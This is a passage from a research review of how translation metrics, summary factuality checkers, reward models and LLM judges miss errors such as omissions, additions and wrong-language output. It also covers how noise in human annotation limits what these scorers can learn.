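Annotators reviewing existing marks added more than they deleted in every case, so missed errors are a bigger problem than false marks. They deleted only a slightly larger share of the automatic marks than of a colleague's, but they added far more marks when reviewing the automatic ones. The automatic systems, built on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, had marked too few errors. Humans starting from scratch had found 2.7 times as many.

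Annotators also agreed more after a second look. For English to German, the character F1 between two annotators rose from 0.32 to 0.39 after one had revised their own marks and the other had revised a third person's. Starting from automatic marks generally raised agreement too, and took 2% to 12% less time than annotating from scratch. But an F1 of 0.39 is still low, so overlooked errors explain only part of the disagreement. The rest presumably comes from differences over error boundaries, severity and what counts as an error.

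People who revise existing error marks may also accept too many wrong ones. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to text that none of the three original annotators had marked. Annotators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few people account for much of these averages, including one who kept 79% of the false marks.

### Weak scorers or noisy labels

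Lavie and colleagues attribute the WMT25 results to a failure of the scorers, because a second human did so much better. The low agreement among humans could also mean that a good part of the apparent error comes from the labels. The best evidence for distinguishing these explanations comes from *Beyond Prompts*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Yandex and HSE University.

They had three professional linguists annotate each of 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. They used two of the annotations as the standard and the third to measure how well experts agree. Assessors with good English but no training in translation annotated the same texts, and the original WMT annotations were available too. The table counts any overlap as a match.

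| Annotator or scorer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% |
| Assessor, comparing translations | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8% |
| WMT annotator | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt | 24.6% | 43.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with the ORBIT-SC prompt | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| ORBIT-MC, three models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

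The two GPT-5.4 rows are evidence of weak scorers. Both use the same model and human labels, but F1 rises from 31.3% with the older prompt to 48.7% with ORBIT-SC, which combines short instructions with examples that several experts had annotated together. Noisy labels can't account for that difference, so the older prompt was missing errors that the model could find.

The WMT row is evidence of noisy labels. The WMT annotators marked about an eighth of the errors an expert marked, though most of what they marked was correct. Spending less time per segment probably explains much of the gap. Experts took a median of 14 minutes per segment, while WMT25's English-to-Russian annotators took a little over a minute.

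If the WMT annotations were the standard instead, even an expert would look imprecise, with a precision of about 12% and a recall of about 62%. ORBIT-SC has almost the same figures on WMT25's English-to-Italian data, with a precision of 11.6% and a recall of 60.1%. This doesn't prove that its extra marks are correct, because a scorer that raises many false alarms would look the same. But low precision on ESA data is weak evidence against a scorer. Perrella and colleagues found a similar pattern in the WMT25 submissions, whose average precision was 22% against MQM annotations and 10% against ESA, although the languages also differed.

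Recall is more telling than precision, because an error that the annotator missed can't lower it. xCOMET-XXL found 18% of the errors in the expert annotations, which is low even allowing for the experts' thoroughness. On WMT25's ESA data, with partial credit, its recall was somewhat higher, at 28%, but its precision was only 7%.

False marks can do harm if another program acts on them. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct translations, first with quality scores as a guide and then with xCOMET's marks as well. With scores alone, the corrected translations lost some numbers and other details that had been right, and with the marks added they lost slightly more. Marking a correct number seems to make the model more likely to change it.

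Whether ORBIT has reached expert level depends on the matching rule. Under partial credit, the third expert has an F1 of about 40%, compared with 39.6% for ORBIT-SC running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. The expert is ahead because the models tend to mark more text than the experts do. When GPT-5.4 matched marks that described the same error, the expert and the ORBIT-SC versions were about level again. That comparison may favour the models, since GPT-5.4 was also one of the scorers.

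The third expert and GPT-5.4 also had difficulty judging severity. The expert marked 65% of the major errors, but rated only 54% at 3 or higher on the study's five-point severity scale. GPT-5.4 marked 75% and rated 61% at 3 or higher. Both therefore gave about a sixth of the major errors they found a rating low enough to pass as trivial.

Comparison with a language model can also reveal faulty human labels. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the Apple study found agreement near or below zero between two rounds of human annotation, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. The most likely explanation is a problem in the round that Gemini matched less well, although a model and an annotator could also miss the same errors.

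The Yandex researchers had a group of experts annotate 600 further translations, then revise their annotations after seeing ORBIT-MC's marks. The experts' average rose from 5.6 to 7.0 errors per segment, compared with ORBIT-MC's 8.1, so some of the scorer's extra marks were probably real errors that the experts had missed. But the researchers planted no false marks in this test, so we don't know how many the experts would have accepted. Riley and colleagues' annotators had accepted up to a quarter of the false marks planted in their work.

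## Summaries and chat answers

A translation should carry over everything in its source, so a missing phrase is nearly always worth checking. A summary has to leave out most of the article, and a chat answer usually has no source text, so whether a missing fact counts as an error depends on what the reader needed, and people can disagree about that. Invented content is easier to define, because an annotator can check it against the article or look it up.

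### Which errors summary scorers track

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,250 machine-written news summaries. Three of them checked each sentence and gave it at least one error type if they judged it not factual. On a sample of 201 sentences, the majority label agreed closely with an expert's (kappa of 0.86).

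They then tested existing scorers against these labels. To see which errors each scorer tracked, they left out one group of errors at a time and measured how far its correlation with the labels fell. The examples in the table come from summaries of an article about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US regulator approved in 2019.

| Error group | Example | Scorers that tracked it | Scorers that did not |
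|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content within a statement | The regulator "rejected" the vaccine | FactCC (best), DAE, QAGS | ROUGE-L, FEQA |
| Wrong links between statements | Human trials come before DNA sequencing | DAE (best) | FactCC, QAGS, FEQA |
| Content the article can't confirm | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | BERTScore, ROUGE-L, FactCC, DAE | – |

The types of error each metric detects mostly fit its design. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary, so it reacts to outside material but not to one wrong verb. FactCC was trained on artificial errors such as swapped pronouns, from which it apparently learned little about how sentences connect. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical relation in the summary. FEQA and QAGS generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary and the article.

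BERTScore here compares the summary with the article. Its precision, which measures how well the words in the summary match words in the article, had a correlation of 0.27 with the human labels, the highest of any scorer. Its recall, which measures how well the words in the article match words in the summary, reached only 0.14, which is unsurprising because even a perfect summary leaves most of the article unmatched.

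These correlations are low, and the profiles may not be stable. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) ran a similar analysis on the same labels and found DAE best on unverifiable content but unsatisfactory on the other two groups. That contradicts the earlier result for links between statements. A different version of DAE or a different calculation might explain the discrepancy.

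### Invented, distorted and missing content

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) merged nine labelled datasets and mapped four of them to shared error types. Extrinsic errors add information that isn't in the article, while intrinsic errors distort the article's content. The table shows how often five scorers flagged summaries whose only error was an extrinsic or intrinsic error in a noun phrase. CNN/DM summaries usually have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries are one sentence long and worded more freely.

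| Scorer | CNN/DM, distorted | CNN/DM, invented | XSum, distorted | XSum, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 63% | 72% | 33% | 41% |
| SummaC-ZS | 66% | 82% | 50% | 49% |
| SummaC-Conv | 63% | 76% | 54% | 65% |
| QAFactEval | 56% | 79% | 67% | 55% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning prompt | 54% | 62% | 83% | 77% |

On CNN/DM, all nine scorers in the study detected invented noun phrases more often than distorted ones. On XSum, six of the eight scorers with results detected distorted noun phrases more often. So invented content is not always easier to detect, even within news summaries. No scorer was best on every error type.

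A scorer can also achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. Despite its high recall on XSum, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound summaries) of only 50% to 61%, depending on the age of the summarization system. Flagging every summary would score 50%. For example, a scorer that flags 80% of faulty summaries and has a balanced accuracy of 56% approves only 32% of the sound ones.

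Neither study can show how well these scorers detect omissions. FRANK has no omission category. One of the datasets that Tang and colleagues merged has one, but they counted summaries whose only errors were omissions, additions or duplications as consistent with the article. This is a reasonable definition of consistency, since leaving something out needn't make a summary false, but a scorer then loses accuracy if it penalizes such a summary for dropping the main point.

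Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. About 90% of the summaries used for the results by error type came from systems that were already outdated in 2022. On CNN/DM, the scorers' balanced accuracy was roughly 10 points lower on summaries from the newest systems than on those from the oldest.

### What a preference label leaves out

Most chat reward models are trained on preference labels that record which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. If the annotator prefers a confident answer with the wrong train time to a hesitant one with the right time, the label is the same as if the confident answer had been right.

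The usual training loss makes it possible to work out what a reward model learns from such labels. Suppose that annotators notice a factual error in one pair out of five and otherwise choose without regard to it. The correct answer then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, and the gap in reward that best fits the labels is

ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

If they notice a needless refusal nine times out of ten, the helpful answer wins 95% of the time, and the best gap is

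ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

This reward model penalizes a refusal seven times as heavily as a false statement. It fits its labels perfectly, and a test on new labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal a problem.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) uses a regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowers a text's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for these errors, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by language models.

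Refusals lowered the rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request also lowered it, but by much less. Four error types, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in less than 1% of the texts, so the study can't show that raters would ignore them.

The small weight on factual errors may mean that raters don't mind such errors much, or that they don't see them. The regression can't separate these explanations because it relies on crowdworkers' error marks, and if those marks are unreliable, the estimated weight shrinks towards zero.

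### Assertive answers hide their errors

A second experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss many factual errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, then annotated the answers more carefully themselves and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The table leaves out refusals. "Misrepresents the request" means the answer changes or contradicts information the user supplied, such as the article to summarize.

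| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Misrepresents the request, crowd | Misrepresents the request, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors in cautious answers more than three times as often as in assertive ones. But the experts found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

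The experts checked only 300 answers across five styles (the three compared here and two that varied the complexity of the language), so each of their factual error rates probably rests on 6 to 14 faulty answers. That is too few to be sure of the order of the three rates. The gap between crowd and experts is much less likely to be due to chance, at least for the assertive answers, where the crowd's rate was less than a tenth of the experts'.

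Crowdworkers also gave higher overall ratings to texts they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. But if tone did raise them, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward a style in which annotators overlook errors.

Hosking and colleagues suggest trained annotators and careful aggregation as partial remedies. Asking for labels by error type isn't enough by itself. Their crowdworkers had a checklist but still marked answers to a different question as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad general impression seems to affect ratings on the individual criteria.

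### Preferences by criterion

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected separate preferences for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators called 72.4% of the pairs a tie on truthfulness but only 13.8% a tie overall. So in at least 58.6% of the pairs, they judged the answers equally truthful but still preferred one overall, which must have been for other reasons.

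This is partly because Mikhailov and colleagues left out questions that required expert knowledge or a lot of fact-checking. Truthfulness would presumably decide more pairs in medicine or law. Still, a reward model trained only on the overall labels would learn very little about truthfulness from this data.

They also tested twelve language models as judges. The next table gives four of the models' macro-F1 scores, which are averages of the F1 for the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie). The last row gives the score for a program that always predicts a tie.

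| Judge | Relevance | Truthfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.1 | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0 | 28.8 | 48.1 |
| Always a tie | 15.0 | 27.8 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o mini is within two points of the other judges on overall quality, but on truthfulness it barely beats the program that always predicts a tie. A developer who compared the judges only on overall preferences would miss this weakness.

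The judges also named a winner far more often than the annotators did, which lowered their results, especially on truthfulness and safety. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one as better overall 9 points more often than the annotators did. The five best judges agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28), so a majority vote among them did not beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Only one annotator labelled each pair before a review, so nobody knows how well a second human would have done.

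These criteria are broader than error types. Truthfulness covers both invented facts and wrong numbers or names, and a missing fact would probably fall under relevance, which measures whether the answer completes the user's request.

### Planting errors in chat answers

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) worked around the lack of labels by planting known errors in answers by GPT-4 Turbo. They used the same model to introduce one type of error at a time, and students checked that each error deserved a lower score. The set has 2,400 altered answers, including harmless rewrites whose scores should not change.

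The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, now used as a judge, did not lower its score. For the harmless rewrites in the last row, a high figure is good.

| Change to the answer | Score only | Explanation, then score | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical fact removed | 94% | 64% | 99% |
| False fact added | 65% | 56% | 74% |
| Number changed | 70% | 59% | 77% |
| Name changed | 67% | 51% | 67% |
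| Does less than the user asked | 68% | 43% | 92% |
| Does more than the user asked | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Calculation error | 19% | 23% | 32% |
| Harmless rewrite | 83% | 71% | 96% |

With the score-only prompt, removing a critical fact lowered the score in only 6% of cases, while a harmless rewrite changed it in 17%. Asking for an explanation reduced the missed errors from 94% to 64%, but harmless rewrites then changed the score in 29% of cases, so some of the apparent improvement is probably noise. The rubric prompt had the opposite problem, with scores that changed too little. Its 1-to-3 scale leaves little room to penalize a single error, although widening the scale to 5 points helped only slightly.

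Translation scorers did better on omissions than on additions, but this judge did worse on omissions. Part of the reason may be that a translation scorer can compare the output with the source, while nothing in a chat question shows that a particular fact is missing. But the judge was also more than twice as likely to miss an answer that did too little as one that did too much, even though users state such requirements, for example by asking for five tips. That difference nearly vanished when the judge wrote an explanation first, but it returned with the rubric, so it depends heavily on the prompt.

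Giving the judge the original answer as a reference helped a great deal, and it then gave a perfect score to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. But it also gave less than a perfect score to 37% of the harmless rewrites. Most real chat questions have no reference answer, so this method usually can't be used for them.

Explanations were only slightly more informative than scores. In some cases GPT-4 Turbo described the planted error but left the score unchanged. An explanation can also make a wrong verdict sound convincing. Mikhailov and colleagues asked people to read explanations for verdicts that disagreed with the human label. The readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human label from 2%.

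### Newer judges and harder errors

Judges have improved on planted errors since 2024. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a sound and a flawed answer to each of 2,092 questions from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. The flaw was a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or an omission, typically of a qualification. Most of the seven judges they tested chose the sound answer more than 90% of the time in most conditions.

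Li and colleagues also built 139 harder pairs, without using the judges' mistakes to select them. Guessing would get 50%.

| Judge | All hard pairs | Fabricated fact (39 pairs) | Omission (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 67% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 77% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 56% | 57% |
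| GPT-4o | 60% | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 27% | 52% |

The best judge overall got 81% of the fabrications right and 37% of the omissions. Thirty pairs are too few to rank the judges on omissions, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from 23% to 52%. Still, no judge was reliably better than chance on omissions, but four clearly were on fabrications.

A result below 50% suggests that the judges sometimes preferred the incomplete answer. An answer without its qualifications may seem more direct, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also favored assertive answers. Alternatively, some of the missing qualifications may not have mattered, which was also a problem with real omissions in translation.

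The percentages also depend on which model wrote the errors. Claude's pairs were up to 40 points harder than GPT-4o's, even when the errors were similarly subtle. All seven judges are older than the models that led WMT26, so a current judge might do considerably better.

Human labels can't yet settle the question. According to Li and colleagues, no benchmark of naturally occurring answers records whether one answer in a pair omits something or overclaims. *JuICE* (2026) has human labels for individual errors in long answers, but only cultural and linguistic ones. It also cites research that found only moderate agreement between language models and people on which words are wrong.

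Until such labels exist, planted errors will remain the main evidence on omissions, so their quality matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers. A language model checks that each error is of the intended type and could plausibly change the diagnosis or treatment, and clinicians also review errors. These checks should exclude trivial errors, but they don't guarantee realistic ones. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) found that simple synthetic errors did not resemble those summarization models made on XSum.

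### Reward model benchmarks

Benchmarks for reward models usually sort their tests by skill instead of by error. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced new prompts, on which reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Except in the ties subset, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four.

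The lower scores may be at least partly due to the test format rather than to errors that are harder to detect. Guessing would score 50% on the original benchmark, which used pairs, but 25% on this one, which sets one good answer against three bad ones. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any single bad one 90% of the time, independently, would rank it above all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, a drop of 17 points from the format alone.

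The subsets can show that a reward model is weak on factual questions, but not whether it misses wrong dates, invented names or missing facts. The bad answers in a subset come from several language models and can differ from the good one in many ways at once. Malik and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlate highly with performance in later use, which makes the benchmark useful for choosing a reward model.

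### Answers in other languages

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges and reward models penalize foreign words in an answer. The researchers had GPT-4o insert words from other languages into good answers in seven languages, then checked the results. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the clean version and how often it agreed with human preferences on ordinary chat answers. Guessing would get 50% on both.

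| Scorer | Type | Foreign words | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator | Fine-tuned judge | 98% | 63% |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 88% | 74% |
| Skywork-Reward | Reward model | 84% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted judge | 83% | 72% |
| Tulu 2.5 | Reward model | 71% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 69% | 73% |

The Self-Taught Evaluator was the best of the twelve scorers at penalizing foreign words and the worst at predicting chat preferences. GPT-4o failed to prefer the clean answer in nearly a third of cases, although the corrupted answer differed only in the words GPT-4o itself had inserted.

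Inserted words are an easier test than a fluent answer entirely in the wrong language, because they disrupt the text and a scorer can penalize them as awkward without checking which language the user wanted. *MM-Eval* does not pair good answers with equally fluent ones in a different language, the case where many translation scorers failed, and *PRIMEAPE* has no separate criterion for language. It is therefore unclear how often reward models would choose the wrong language in such pairs.

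Son and colleagues tested whether scorers treat the same fault equally across languages. They took reading-comprehension exercises in 122 languages and made bad versions by mixing passages, questions and answer options from different exercises. For each language, they measured the average gap (ΔS) between a scorer's scores for the good and bad versions. Their consistency index divides each language's gap by the largest one and averages the results. For example, gaps of 4, 3 and 1 points in three languages give (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67, and equal gaps give 1.

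In languages with little training data, the scorers tended to score the good versions lower and the bad ones higher than they did in other languages. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still penalize an incoherent answer much less in one language than in another.

*M-RewardBench* (2024), which covers 23 languages, also reports a significant gap between English and the others. Reward models did better in languages with more resources and where the test's translations were better, so flaws in the translated test may account for part of the gap. By contrast, Mikhailov and colleagues' judges agreed with humans best in Hindi, with a median macro-F1 of 56.2, and no other language, including English, exceeded 44.5. Hindi annotators almost never called a tie on overall quality, which probably made their choices easier to predict for judges that seldom call ties.

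## Why scorers of different design miss the same errors

COMET, MetricX and CometKiwi process text differently, but their developers train them largely on the same WMT annotations and start from similar multilingual models. Many scorers never receive the requested language as input. Any of these factors could cause scorers to miss the same errors, but each would need a different fix. If the annotations contain too few examples of an error, adding some should help. If the underlying model gives Catalan and Spanish nearly the same vectors, a larger model of the same kind may do no better. If the input doesn't include the requested language, a scorer can't learn to check for it through training alone.

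### Rare errors barely affect training

A regression scorer learns only from total scores, so an error type affects training to the extent that it changes those totals. The table shows each type's share of all MQM penalty points in Freitag and colleagues' data, counting only machine translations.

| Category | English→German | Chinese→English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 53% | 60% |
| Omission | 3.8% | 9.5% |
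| Untranslated text | 3.7% | – |
| Non-translation | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Addition | 1.0% | 0.5% |

This data has no category for text in the wrong language, so it can't show how common that error is. Direct assessments, which Zouhar and colleagues call the most abundant source of training data, have no error categories at all.

Additions are unusual because human translators make more of them than machines do. In English-to-German translation, human translations lost 2.7 times as many points to additions as machine translations did, and in Chinese-to-English translation they lost 4.4 times as many. This may be because translators add words to make a text read well. Human translations also scored much better overall, so a scorer trained on both human and machine translations could learn that an added phrase is harmless, or even a good sign.

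A small calculation shows how little a scorer loses by ignoring a rare error. Suppose its predictions are typically off by 4 MQM points, so its average squared error is 4² = 16. Additions occur in 1% of segments and should cost 2 points each. Text in the wrong language occurs once in 10,000 segments and should cost 25 points. Ignoring them adds roughly this much to the average squared error:

additions: 0.01 × 2² = 0.04

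wrong language: 0.0001 × 25² = 0.06

If the scorer instead reduces its typical error on everything else from 4.00 to 3.99 points, it gains 16 − 15.92 = 0.08. That improvement counts for more in training than learning about either error, even though one of those errors makes a translation useless.

Missed errors weaken the signal further. If annotators overlook half of all omissions, the penalty that best fits their scores is half what it should be. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that annotators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations when they saw two versions side by side. Only part of the increase came from errors they had previously labeled as terminology or style.

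### Adding artificial errors

If rarity is the problem, a scorer should improve once its training data contains more examples of the rare errors. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, tried this by altering WMT translations and assigning each altered version an MQM score. They gave 25, the worst score, to empty translations and to unrelated sentences of similar length in the right language. They made truncated translations by removing one sentence or the last 20–80% of the words, and scored these between 5 and 25. They added one example of each kind per 100 ordinary ones in the first stage of training, and one per 5,000 in the second.

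They then tested how often the scorer preferred the original to a damaged version. The last three columns show the same MetricX-24 model with different additions to its MQM training data.

| Damage | MetricX-23 | No additions | With direct assessments | With artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100.0% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 94.1% |
| Truncated | 57.8% | 68.8% | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 88.1% | 81.0% | 92.1% | 99.1% |
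| Duplicated | 38.1% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| Final punctuation removed | 66.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The jump from 51% to 94% on empty translations is good evidence for the rarity explanation, although Juraska and colleagues could run each experiment only once. But rarity alone doesn't make scorers miss an error. The model without additions already recognised random strings of words 99.9% of the time, presumably because they resemble the broken grammar in ordinary training data. Scorers seem to miss errors that are both rare and unlike the common ones.

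The benefit of artificial examples is also narrow. MetricX-23's examples included empty translations but no truncated or duplicated ones, and it improved on the empty translations but not on the other two. Its detection of missing punctuation didn't improve even with examples. Juraska and colleagues suspect that those examples were labeled wrongly, because they removed punctuation from human references and assumed that the references had no other errors.

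On ordinary WMT23 translations, the artificial errors changed segment accuracy by less than one percentage point in every direction tested, so a developer who looked only at agreement with annotators would have had no reason to add them.

None of the artificial classes covers text in the wrong language or a plausible added phrase. The truncation examples would cover the loss of "except on Sundays", the last 23% of the train sentence, but not a phrase missing from the middle. The test items were also made the same way as the training items. Vamvas and Sennrich's omission tagger did very well under those conditions but missed most real omissions, so the figures above 94% probably overstate the gain in practice.

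Artificial labels can also become outdated when the scoring scale changes. Juraska and colleagues removed the 25-point ceiling for MetricX-25 because a long segment can contain more than 25 points' worth of errors, but they kept 25 as the label for the worst artificial examples. That may be why MetricX-25 gave empty translations middling scores in the test by Knowles and colleagues.

Adding direct assessments also helped with truncated and unrelated text. These ratings go back to 2015 and cover over 40 more language pairs, so they presumably include more badly broken output. The 2022 MetricX models allow a similar comparison on ACES. The table shows the share of ACES pairs ranked correctly, calculated from Moghe and colleagues' results.

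| Error | XL, direct assessments | XL, MQM | XXL, direct assessments | XXL, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70% | 36% | 65% | 45% |
| Omission | 93% | 84% | 92% | 77% |
| Less specific than the source | 69% | 80% | 62% | 78% |
| More specific than the source | 85% | 86% | 79% | 88% |

After training on MQM scores, the models got better at detecting subtle differences in meaning but worse at detecting added and missing phrases. Scarce examples of additions could explain the decline, but so could the fact that MQM data covers only a few language pairs, since training on it can undo what a scorer learned about others. Juraska and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MQM scores lowered system accuracy from 87.6% to 82.9% for English to Czech, which has no MQM training data.

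### More data and larger models

Cometoid is a reference-free scorer that learned from COMET-22's scores instead of human ones. Three versions differ in how much WMT data their developers used. CometKiwi is a useful comparison because it is also reference-free and uses the same pretrained encoder, InfoXLM, but learned from human scores. The table shows τ on ACES.

| Error | Cometoid, data to 2021 | Cometoid, data to 2022 | Cometoid, data to 2023 | CometKiwi |
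|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.658 | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.918 |
| Mistranslation | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.502 | 0.614 |
| Addition | −0.339 | −0.301 | −0.253 | 0.536 |
| Wrong language | −0.454 | −0.472 | −0.319 | −0.307 |

Moghe and colleagues conclude that more training data helps, and the version with the most data is the best of the three in nearly every category. But it still gives the higher score to the translation in the wrong language in about two thirds of pairs, and to the one with an added phrase in 63%. More data of the same kind leaves the proportion of rare errors roughly unchanged, and Cometoid can't learn to penalize an error that COMET-22 doesn't penalize.

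CometKiwi and Cometoid are far apart on additions but almost equal on wrong-language text. This suggests that detecting additions depends on the training labels, while wrong-language failures come from something the two scorers share, either the encoder or the lack of information about the requested language. The scorers may differ in other ways too, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Larger models make the wrong-language problem worse. XL and XXL are two sizes of the same underlying model.

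| Scorer | Wrong language, XL | Wrong language, XXL | Mistranslation, XL | Mistranslation, XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.380 | −0.537 | 0.624 | 0.653 |
| xCOMET | −0.367 | −0.507 | 0.570 | 0.547 |
| MetricX 2022, direct assessments | 0.521 | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
| MetricX 2022, MQM | −0.126 | −0.321 | 0.523 | 0.578 |

τ on wrong-language pairs fell by at least 0.14 in all four comparisons, while τ on mistranslations rose slightly in three of them. The original CometKiwi, which is smaller still, had −0.307 and 0.614. However, its developers changed both the encoder and the training data for the XL version, so that step doesn't isolate size. When Moghe and colleagues left out examples affected by a change in preprocessing, the XL version was only 0.014 below the original on wrong-language pairs, and the XXL version was 0.173 below it.

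Language-neutral vectors, unlike a lack of capacity, can explain this pattern, because a larger model may more reliably detect that the human-translated Catalan sentence is faithful to the source.

Model size has no consistent effect on how well scorers handle additions. The larger reference-free ReMedy model did much better on them than the smaller one, but xCOMET's τ fell from 0.169 for XL to −0.119 for XXL.

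### Labels that describe the error

Language models can produce far more error annotations than people can. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate about 20,700 Chinese-to-English and 10,100 English-to-German segments, converted the annotations into scores, and trained a reference-free COMET on those scores. They compared it with a COMET trained on human annotations. The table shows each model's rank correlation with human scores on held-out segments.

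| Test segments | Chinese→English, human labels | Chinese→English, GPT-4o labels | English→German, human labels | English→German, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.410 | 0.381 | 0.325 | 0.188 |
| Lowest quality (below 0.8) | 0.425 | 0.526 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Highest quality (0.9 to 1) | 0.020 | −0.128 | −0.012 | −0.190 |

Training on GPT-4o's labels worked better than training on human labels for poor translations, but worse overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more consistent than human annotators, which would make its labels easier to learn from. They also report that its labels gave a higher linear correlation for both language pairs, but their own figure for German is lower (0.447, against 0.503 with human labels).

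This is some evidence that noisy labels limit scorers' performance, but not about particular error types, since COMET still received only a total score for each segment. Language models also mark a different mix of errors than humans do. *MQM-APE* (2024) found that 27% of the errors its language-model evaluator marked were awkward style, whereas human annotators concentrated more on mistranslation. A scorer trained on such labels might become stricter about wording without getting better at detecting rare accuracy errors.

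Reinforcement learning can use the error type directly. For *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues collected 5,000 English-to-Malayalam translations with human scores and short remarks such as "Missed some parts", which DeepSeek-V3 turned into error categories. A small language model then wrote four evaluations of each translation, and training made evaluations with above-average rewards more likely. In the best setup, a quarter of the reward depended on the error categories:

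error reward = number of categories in both lists / number of categories in either list

If the model lists an addition and a mistranslation but the reference list has only the mistranslation, this reward is 1/2. A model that predicts the right score but lists the wrong errors loses part of its reward, which can't happen when the score is the only label.

The error reward's benefit was small and inconsistent. It raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.550 to 0.571 for Gemma 3, but lowered it from 0.292 to 0.283 for Llama 3.2 and from 0.263 to 0.225 for Qwen3. The prompt included the annotators' remarks, even during testing. Without them, the trained Gemma model reached only 0.241, about half of CometKiwi's 0.474. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.562 with the remarks and no extra training, so most of the performance seems to come from the remarks.

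### Combining scorers

Combining scorers, as Moghe and colleagues recommend, should help when the scorers make different mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake they all make. The xCOMET ensemble fits that expectation. It beat both the XL and XXL versions in eight of the ten ACES categories, including additions (0.311) and omissions (0.786). On wrong-language text it scored −0.423, between the XL and XXL scores.

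An ensemble can get worse at detecting one type of error while its overall score improves. KG-BERTScore combines a similarity component with a multilingual knowledge graph. The 2022 version used BERTScore for similarity, which is good at detecting text in the wrong language, and had a τ of 0.306 on wrong-language pairs. The 2023 version used a COMET quality-estimation model instead, and its τ fell to −0.307, the same as CometKiwi's. Its overall ACES score still rose from 17.5 to 18.0 because that score gives wrong-language errors little weight.

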